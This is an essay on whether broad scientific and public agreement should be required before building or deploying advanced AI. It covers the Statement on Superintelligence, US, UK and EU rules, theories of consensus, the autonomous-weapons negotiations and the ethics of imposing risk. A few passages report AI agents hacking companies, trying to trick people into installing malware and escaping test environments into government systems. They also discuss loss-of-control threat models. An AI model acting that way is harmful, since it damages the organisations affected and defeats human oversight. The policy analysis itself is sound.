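# Consensus among stakeholders as a precondition for deploying advanced AI: the arguments and the practical obstacles

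## The demand for agreement and how AI is released now

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they mostly decide when to start using them and when to let others use them. Some scientists, politicians and campaigners think nobody should build or deploy advanced AI until a wider group of people broadly agrees to it. They differ a good deal on who should be in that group and how much agreement is enough.

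The plainest version of the demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched in October 2025. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would end only on two conditions. The first is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026) gives this wording on the institute's behalf in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Because both conditions must be met, a finding of safety would not lift the prohibition if most people still objected.

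The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, along with Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The blogger thezvi counted 32,214 names soon after the launch in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 by November 2025.

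The definition of superintelligence varies slightly between sources. The preamble that thezvi reproduces refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's announcement uses "most cognitive tasks", a threshold that a developer would reach sooner.

The same institute had organised an open letter in March 2023, in which more than 30,000 signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No pause followed. The Statement sets no term, and its prohibition would end only when people agree. It applies only to systems that might plausibly be superintelligent and leaves ordinary products alone, whereas the letter would have halted work on the next ordinary product.

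The Statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so thezvi thought that, by their own forecast, it would stop almost nothing in the near term and do little harm. That argument was easier to make in 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, opened a passage with the words "As we approach superintelligence". If they are right, the Statement's prohibition would already affect work at the leading companies.

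The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the conditions themselves. In an exchange that thezvi recorded, Ball said that a flat "we shouldn't do this ever" would have passed without comment, but that waiting "until proven safe" was worrying because it was unclear how existing research would proceed. This concern has some merit, since researchers may need to experiment on systems close to superintelligence before they can agree that anyone can build it safely, and a strict reading of the prohibition could forbid those experiments. Ball also argued that any worldwide enforcement would need a dangerously powerful global body. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball and was surprised by the objection to them.

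Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about scientists but not the one about the public, because people could refuse a system that every researcher considered safe, and the prohibition would then stand. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions.

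These disputes arise because the Statement makes agreement a precondition, something that must be in place before anyone may act. Suppose a company has a model ready and a survey finds most people opposed to it. If public agreement is a precondition, the company must wait. If it is a goal, the company tries to win people over but may still release the model on schedule. If it is a factor to weigh, a regulator weighs the opposition against the expected benefits and may still approve the release. Many people who speak well of public support for AI want it as a goal but would not accept it as a precondition.

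Four groups come up repeatedly in arguments about whose agreement is needed. Developers are the companies that train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and any one of them can go ahead while the others hold back. Governments make the law and can forbid a release that a company wants. Publics are the people who will live with the results, whether or not they use AI themselves. Rights-holders have a legal right that the decision affects, usually in a copyright, a likeness or a piece of land. Scientists, whom the Statement lists first, are a somewhat different case because the signatories want their agreement for what they know about safety.

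### Building, using and releasing

The Statement is about building superintelligence, which comes before deployment. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), published on launch day, opens by describing a ban that lasts until the technology "can be deployed safely". A company could follow that description and still train a superintelligence, as long as it kept the system switched off or contained, but the signatories asked for companies not to train one.

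The demand for agreement could apply at three different points. If agreement were required before building, a company would need it to start the training run. If it were required before internal deployment, the company could train a model without agreement but could not use it on its own code and experiments. If it were required before release, the company could do both and would need agreement only before giving outsiders access.

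The choice matters because models can do damage before any customer uses them, and a check at the point of release comes too late for a model that escapes during testing. In September 2026 the five legislators who sponsored the main state laws on frontier AI cited reports of AI agents "hacking companies in the real world" and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, which they called a warning shot (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). A British House of Commons committee also noted that agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

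An earlier check rests on less evidence. Before training, nobody can test the model, so those who must agree have only forecasts and the developer's plans. After some months of internal use, they would have test results and a record of incidents, but something could already have gone wrong in those months.

A company can release an AI model by selling access through a website or an app, or by publishing the model's weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that training produces. When it sells access, the weights stay on machines it controls, so it can cut off a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model altogether. In an open-weight release, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and people can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. If a serious danger is discovered later, the company can stop distributing the weights, but it cannot recall or switch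 off existing copies, or force anyone to install a correction.

If people agree to a hosted service and later change their minds, the company or a government can restrict or withdraw it. Withdrawing agreement is no use once a model's weights have been published, so anyone who thinks agreement is necessary has to obtain it before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that Chinese developers in particular are producing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released.

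### Who decides today

In the United States, the company formally decides whether to release an AI model. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315), which give outsiders information about what a company is doing but leave the release decision with the company. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which supported all three, calls them transparency legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that lawmakers could write more precise rules once the risks were clearer. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives a company 15 days to report an incident. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes somewhat further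 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The laws' own sponsors do not think this is enough. Bores and colleagues wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe. They thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, so they asked the laboratories to negotiate among themselves a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They added that such a framework would not replace government action.

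In practice, the companies had less freedom in 2026 than the statutes suggest. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the federal government stepped in twice over the summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials acted out of fear of cyberattacks, in what Axios called "improvised regulation", while the Trump administration still championed deregulation in public. By December, Hashim and colleagues described approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. They also reported that a White House task force on superintelligence had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

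The federal government's agreement has become nearly a precondition for releasing the strongest American models, though Congress never voted to require it. The arrangement depends on officials' judgement about one kind of danger, and later officials could drop it as quickly as the current ones adopted it.

The heads of the three leading companies now accept that outsiders should test frontier models before public release. Axios reports that they disagree about who should make the final decision. Amodei wants a federal agency modeled on the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block a release from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded by industry and overseen by government, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman proposes an international forum under American leadership, which would certify companies and countries and use access to models and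 markets as leverage. Critics suspect that any of these would favor big companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff for a long certification process, over start-ups and open-source developers.

All of this falls short of what the Statement's signatories want. Amodei would limit the power to block a release to four risks (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and would add protections against political favouritism. Under that plan, a model that passed its tests could go on sale even if most of the public objected.

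### Approval, blocking and the missing powers

Three proposals in the US Congress would write government control of AI releases into law. None has been enacted. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The lightest of the three, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, contains no binding federal safety standards.

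The MONITOR Act would create a licensing scheme in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. If an understaffed regulator never finished its review, a developer could not release the model under licensing, but could if the regulator only had the power to block releases. Only licensing therefore makes the government's agreement a full precondition for release, while a power to block is closer to a veto.

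The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would apply earlier in a model's life. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. During development, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues rate the draft the strongest of the three but see its timetable as the main defect, since most measures would start only after 18 months. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. That power would do least for open-weight models, because an order to the developer does not affect copies held by others.

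The act's sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The other two proposals also leave stronger state laws in place. A Senate draft in September, however, combined the power to block models with a clause overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Whether federal law overrides state law determines how many governments have a say. If Congress leaves the states free to legislate, a developer could satisfy the federal government and still face a stricter condition in California or New York.

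Britain is further behind, with no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute, which tests models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that such cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. Several of the ten gaps the committee listed concern the stages at which someone might ask for agreement: weak controls on training and internal deployment, no evidence of safety before release, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases.

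The committee takes a conventional view of whose agreement should count. It says decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with scientists advising. The public would have its say through its representatives. The committee does treat public trust as a goal, because it wants people to adopt AI and the economy to grow as a result.

Filling all ten gaps would still leave Britain with limited control. Firms in the United States and China, where British law does not reach them, develop most of the advanced models, and the committee expects the cheap and freely available ones to spread through the British economy regardless. It has called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes the UK can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

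## What counts as consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "broad scientific consensus" before anyone builds superintelligence, but it does not say how to judge whether that consensus has been reached. Dictionary definitions of the word range from unanimous opinion to something well short of it. Organisations that work by consensus have had to define it more exactly, and their rules differ mainly in what someone who still objects can do.

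### Five tests, from strict to loose

Unanimity is the strictest test of consensus. A proposal passes only if every party accepts it, so a single party can block it without giving a reason. Diplomats often use a slightly softer version, in which the chair asks for objections and the proposal passes if there are none. A state that dislikes the proposal can let it through by staying silent, but a single objection still blocks it.

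Technical standards bodies use a weaker test. EU Regulation 1025/2012, as quoted by Nottingham, an engineer who works on internet standards, defines consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of those with a stake. The process for reaching it must also try to take their views into account. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses nearly the same words and adds that consensus need not mean unanimity. ISO requires this kind of consensus for an international standard.

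Under this test, a party does not block a proposal by complaining once and then dropping the matter, or by objecting to a detail. A lone objector can insist on a hearing and slow things down, but can stop the proposal only if it counts as an important part of the interests concerned. If companies needed this kind of consensus to release an AI model, the Chinese government could block the release, but one small start-up probably could not. It is much harder to say whether Meta or the world's illustrators could. Whoever decides which parties are important therefore has a lot of power over the result.

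The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's protocols, works by "rough consensus". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that if the group required full agreement, one stubborn person could stop the work by repeating "No!". The chair of a working group can declare rough consensus while an objector is still unhappy, but must first make sure that members have properly considered the objection and have a reason for going ahead anyway.

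Suppose an engineer complains that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y is cleaner. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of code similar to X and think an untested design is too risky. The chair can then go ahead with X. But the chair cannot dismiss the complaint just because many people have called it invalid, since that would amount to a vote.

Resnick advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with an option, rather than whether everyone is happy with it. A chair who asks for agreement on two data formats in turn may hear complaints about both and conclude that the group is stuck, even though most of the complaints are matters of taste. Resnick is just as wary of agreement that comes too easily. Objectors sometimes give up because they are tired of arguing, or two sides each drop a sound objection to the other's proposal. Neither case is consensus,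 because the faults they found are still there, and a lack of objections is not consensus either if people are silent because they don't care.

A lone objector in the IETF can force the group to give a reason, and can appeal if the chair seems to have judged wrongly. The number of people on each side matters much less than their reasons. Resnick argues that a group with a hundred people in favour and five against might not have rough consensus, because the five may have found a fault that nobody has addressed. A group could still have rough consensus with only five in favour if the hundred who object have given no valid reason.

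This works when people trust the chair and argument can settle the dispute. Researchers could perhaps use it to decide whether a method of containing a dangerous model is good enough. It would be less useful for disagreements about whether superintelligence is desirable, because no test result would resolve the objection of someone who does not want it.

The two remaining tests rely on counting votes. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, often two-thirds. At that threshold, one objector cannot block a decision alone, but a group of just over a third can. Under simple majority rule, a lone objector can only vote and try to persuade others, and the losing side must accept the result even if nobody has answered its objections.

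The order of strictness is only approximate. A proposal with 95% support would win a two-thirds vote but fail the IETF's test if the other 5% had pointed out a serious flaw and the majority had ignored it.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose between such rules. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which later decisions will go their way. That person weighs external costs against decision costs. External costs are the harm that other people's decisions may do to them, and decision costs are the time and effort, including bargaining, that it takes to reach agreement. As the share of people who must agree rises, external costs fall and decision costs rise. The best rule is the one with the lowest total.

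*The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock's 1962 chapter on external costs, uses the example of an oil field with many owners. If everyone drills as fast as they can, they all lose, so an owner with unusually modern equipment might welcome a collective limit. But if the owners set quotas by majority vote, the majority may choose a limit that suits older equipment. Only a rule that gives every owner a veto guarantees that the owner with modern equipment will not lose out. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always choose unanimity.

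Buchanan and Tullock do not think everybody has to benefit directly, because the winners can pay the losers. When a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the neighbours could pay towards smoke-abatement equipment. If the smoke does more damage than the equipment costs, some payment exists that both sides would accept. If no payment would satisfy everyone, they say, the harm was only apparent. This conclusion is rather harsh, since it starts from the factory's freedom to pollute and depends on how much the neighbours can afford. Under the same reasoning, people who fear an AI model would pay its developer to hold it back.

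Decision costs rise largely because of hold-outs, parties who withhold agreement on principle or to get a better deal. If everyone must agree, each person's consent is worth as much as the whole deal, because there is no deal without it. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the book's next chapter, describes how this encourages people to hide what they would accept and press for a larger share. People make fewer concessions in a large group than in a two-person negotiation, because each feels less responsible if the talks collapse and is less sure what the others will do.

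Under majority rule, a group can replace a member who demands too much with another voter, so Buchanan and Tullock expect decision costs to fall sharply as soon as a group gives up strict unanimity. They give the example of towns where the owners of 20% of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. A builder there needs the owners of about 80% of that property to go along. This is far easier than if every owner had to agree, because the last one could then demand almost any price.

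As an invented example, let *p* be the share of people who must agree, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the external cost is 100(1 − *p*)² and the decision cost is 50*p*². The total is 37.5 under a simple majority and 50 under unanimity. It is lowest, at about 33, when two-thirds must agree. If bad decisions do four times as much harm, the best share rises to eight-ninths.

People who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone think its external cost is enormous, so under Buchanan and Tullock's model they have good reason to want near-unanimity. The model needs some adapting, because it describes collective decisions that bind a whole group, whereas a company that releases an AI system today imposes external costs on outsiders without asking for their votes. Applying the model to a precondition for deployment requires treating the release as the group's decision and counting everyone who might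 be affected as a member.

The intermediate answer also depends on the shapes of the two cost curves. Buchanan and Tullock generally assumed that each extra supporter removes less external cost than the one before and takes more effort to win over. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how both assumptions can fail. When a decision might take away somebody's property, a two-thirds rule may protect the owner hardly better than a simple majority, and the external cost stays high until nearly everyone must agree. Persuasion may also get easier as support grows, because people are more willing to join a large camp than a small one.

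With curves like these, the best rule is either unanimity or no collective decision at all, with everyone free to act alone. Unanimity is better if the decision cost of getting everyone to agree is lower than the external cost of letting everyone act alone, and worse if it is higher. If the two costs are equal, both rules are equally good. Nguyen also describes a case in which every fall in external cost is exactly matched by a rise in decision cost, so all rules are equally good and people have to choose on some other ground.

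Nobody has measured either curve for AI, so the model cannot be used to identify a sensible compromise, such as approval by two-thirds of governments. It explains why a person who fears catastrophe and a person who fears endless negotiation want different rules, but it does not show which fear is more accurate.

### How quickly many vetoes add up

Under unanimity, a good proposal can fail even if nearly everybody is inclined to accept it. If each party independently accepts a sound proposal with probability 0.95, the chance that all *n* parties accept it is 0.95ⁿ. That is about 36% for twenty parties and about one in 20,000 for 193, the number of United Nations member states.

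If each party is 99% likely to accept, all 193 states do so about 14% of the time. For an even chance of success, each would have to be about 99.6% likely to accept. Relaxing the rule slightly makes a big difference. With twenty parties at 95%, a rule that lets the proposal pass over one objection raises the chance of success from 36% to 74%. (Looser rules let more bad proposals through as well.)

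These figures are unreliable as forecasts because governments and companies do not decide independently. Allies tend to vote together, and if all 193 states followed one leader who was 95% likely to accept, the chance of unanimity would be 95%. Parties also bargain. They can rewrite a proposal until the objectors accept it, or offer them money or a concession on another issue. This makes agreement more likely, but the final proposal may differ from the original. Hold-outs make agreement less likely, since a party that likes the proposal may refuse it in the hope of being paid.

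Pressure can also produce unanimity without much real agreement. Nguyen gives the example of Communist parties whose members vote almost unanimously because others can see their votes and dissent could ruin their careers. A unanimous vote by AI companies that all depend on the same government for contracts would deserve similar suspicion.

### Autonomous weapons and the single veto

The negotiations on autonomous weapons are a good test of strict consensus, because most governments want rules and a few powerful ones do not. These weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

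In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the group write possible contents for a treaty without anyone conceding that there should be one. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, prepared a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

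That same month, all 128 parties agreed on a text defining the weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The next step was to be the Convention's Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026, where supporters wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

On the conference's first day, Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and the delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They spent the week meeting informally, as Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained in Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). A state with a veto could therefore use a procedural dispute to disrupt the rest of the conference, without waiting for a proposal it disliked.

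The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most governments at the UN conference disagreed, arguing that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

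*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets after objections, which usually means that states have not agreed on the wording. On Friday, somebody proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present seemed to understand. The majority then made more and more concessions overnight, first accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and then leaving its legal force open.

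At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

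The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold clearly wants a treaty and sees the result as a victory for the two objectors, but Jurist and Deen describe much the same outcome. The ambassador's optimism looks hard to justify. The experts may well produce a useful text, but Russia and the United States can veto it in 2028, just as they could in 2026.

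The same governments have behaved differently in the UN General Assembly, where a resolution can pass despite objections. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and China and Israel were among the states that abstained. The United States neither voted against nor abstained. In the full Assembly that December, 152 states voted in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

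Support stayed at about that level. The Assembly passed a second resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, after a committee vote of 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

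These lopsided votes overstate the support for a treaty. The 2025 resolution only called on the Convention's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation", and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticized it for not even ordering another round of informal talks. A government can vote for such a text without committing to anything. The count of 98 states is a better guide to support for a treaty. If all 98 are parties to the Convention, they make up about three-quarters of its membership, enough to start negotiations under a two-thirds rule.

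A two-thirds rule would not have made Russia or the United States join a treaty. Rauf told Deen that the keenest states are increasingly prepared to negotiate outside the Convention, as an earlier group did in the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined that ban. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons therefore have to choose between a strong treaty without some of the main military powers and a weak text that includes them, which is what the consensus rule in Geneva has produced so far.

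Consensus in Geneva also has the opposite effect from the consensus that the Statement's signatories want. Under the Convention, states must agree before they can restrict a weapon, so a single objector lets armies go on deploying it. The Statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence that would be lifted only by agreement, so a single objector would keep it in place. But governments would first have to agree to the prohibition, and if they tried to do so by treaty under a consensus rule, any country that wanted to build superintelligence could block it.

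### A code without a veto: the EU's general-purpose AI rules

The European Union used a much looser process for its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models, but describes many of them only in broad terms. The Code explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

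The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with about a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics, civil society groups and rights-holders. They worked in four groups under independent chairs and vice-chairs, who were mostly academics and other outside experts. Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Participants commented in writing and at meetings, and the large model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

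The chairs wrote the text and, after each draft, decided which objections to accept. They published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first two listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess, and the third moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. Civil society groups protested, but they had no veto. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

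This process resembles the IETF's rough consensus in that the chairs had to listen to objectors and could then overrule them. But an IETF chair also declares that the group has reached consensus. Nobody declared this of the thousand participants here, and they never voted on the text. Each company decided for itself whether to sign, so only the companies' agreement can be measured. The other participants influenced the drafts, but it is hard to tell from outside how much.

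More than twenty companies were on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. No major Chinese developer was on it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. If the Commission had needed unanimity among the leading American developers, Meta could have stopped the whole Code or demanded changes in return for its signature. xAI could have held out for a text with two fewer chapters. Instead, the other companies went ahead without them.

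The companies could disagree about the Code without changing their legal duties because the Act was already law. Meta still has to comply, but by refusing to sign it gave up a convenient way of proving that it does, and the Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information. The Code also did not require anyone to agree that companies should deploy these models in the first place. EU legislators had already decided that by an ordinary vote, and a company that signs the Code, or proves its compliance some other way, can sell its models in Europe whether or not the other participants approve.

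## The argument from consent to risk

A company that meets the EU's rules can sell its models in Europe even if most Europeans object. Some critics think this wrongs the people who object, because the company puts them in danger without asking. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) compares the situation to a taxi ride. A passenger is riding with two close relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, but the driver at least asks. Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous model could put at risk.

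Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Deploying advanced AI exposes everyone to a risk of grave harm.
2. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk without their consent, unless something else justifies it.
3. People have not consented.
4. Nothing else justifies it.

If all four premises are true, deployment must wait for consent. A developer could avoid this conclusion by making its system so safe that the first premise became false.

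People who make this argument about AI stress different parts of it. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres complains that companies are building an enormously powerful technology "without the permission or consent of the people" and calls this tyranny. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), accuses Dario Amodei of a "nonconsensual choice to gamble with all of our lives". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would let humanity build smarter-than-human AI if it decided to "with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue" (*The choice before us*, Keep the Future Human). A dialogue is a weaker condition than consent, since people can hold one and still disagree.

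Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are often grouped with these writers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites them and Aguirre for the view that nobody may build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. But their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is mainly about the danger. They argue that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI, which would threaten human survival (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). If they are right, consent hardly matters, because a vote in favour would not make the system any safer.

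### How large the risk is

Estimates of the risk vary widely. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts it above 95%. Torres reports figures of 25% from Amodei and 20% from Elon Musk, and quotes Demis Hassabis calling the chance "non-negligible". Amodei's 25% was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction, though Torres presents it as the chance that AI kills everyone.

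AI researchers as a group have given lower figures. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 5%. AI has changed so much since then that the same researchers might now answer quite differently.

Nobody can work out these probabilities from past cases. A reviewer in Lawfare considers Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim unproven, because it depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and so assume from the start that a very intelligent system will reshape it.

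Torres avoids this disagreement by taking the companies at their word. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* compares them to an amateur chemist next door. Anyone who heard a neighbour say that an experiment might kill the whole street would call the police without first checking the chemistry. This argument is strong against a chief executive who believes in a 20% risk and carries on regardless, but it has less force against a developer who thinks the risk is tiny. It also assumes that the executives mean what they say, and Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes their warnings as "politics masked as predictions". People who agree with Noema may still object to the companies' power, but they can't use the executives' warnings as evidence of danger.

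The premise also needs some idea of how small a risk must be to be ignored. Häggström would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance that a new model ends civilisation, since crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which is a lot for one product. Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny chances of enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that an extinction risk below 2% would not justify halting AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers.

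Even a limit that looks strict can allow a large total risk if it applies to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would be more likely dead than alive after 35 releases. A limit would therefore have to cover all companies' releases together, which no single company can promise.

Experts have sometimes gone ahead while still unsure of the risks. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's report on GPT-4 similarly concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risks needed more research, but the company released it anyway. Neither decision ended in catastrophe.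 In 1954, however, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*).

Aguirre's answer is to make developers show that their systems are safe. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a safety guarantee means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. Häggström also puts the burden on developers, and thinks their current tests fall well short of meeting it. On this view the first premise doesn't depend on an agreed estimate, just as a passenger can reasonably refuse to let a taxi driver jump the bridge when the driver has no idea how likely a crash is.

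### Driving, flying and everyday risk

The second premise is harder to defend than it looks. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small risk of death without asking permission, and airlines do the same to people whose houses they fly over. If every risk of grave harm required consent, almost any activity would be wrong, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Robert Nozick raised it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by asking how small the probability of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that risk no longer violates them. A right not to be harmed does not by itself determine that threshold.

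Nozick's solution relied partly on compensation. Society may stop someone from doing something risky, but if the activity is common and important in people's lives, it must compensate that person for the disadvantage. A person with epilepsy who may not drive, for instance, could be owed the cost of taxis, while someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers is owed nothing. Training a frontier model is not a normal part of anyone's life, so a developer would have a weak claim to compensation for a ban, though a patient who lost access to a useful medical tool might have a stronger one.

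The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a more general answer in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to be put at risk, but allows exposing someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people who might be hit by a car also gain from roads, whether they drive or just have food delivered, and all drivers are subject to the same rules on speed, licences and insurance.

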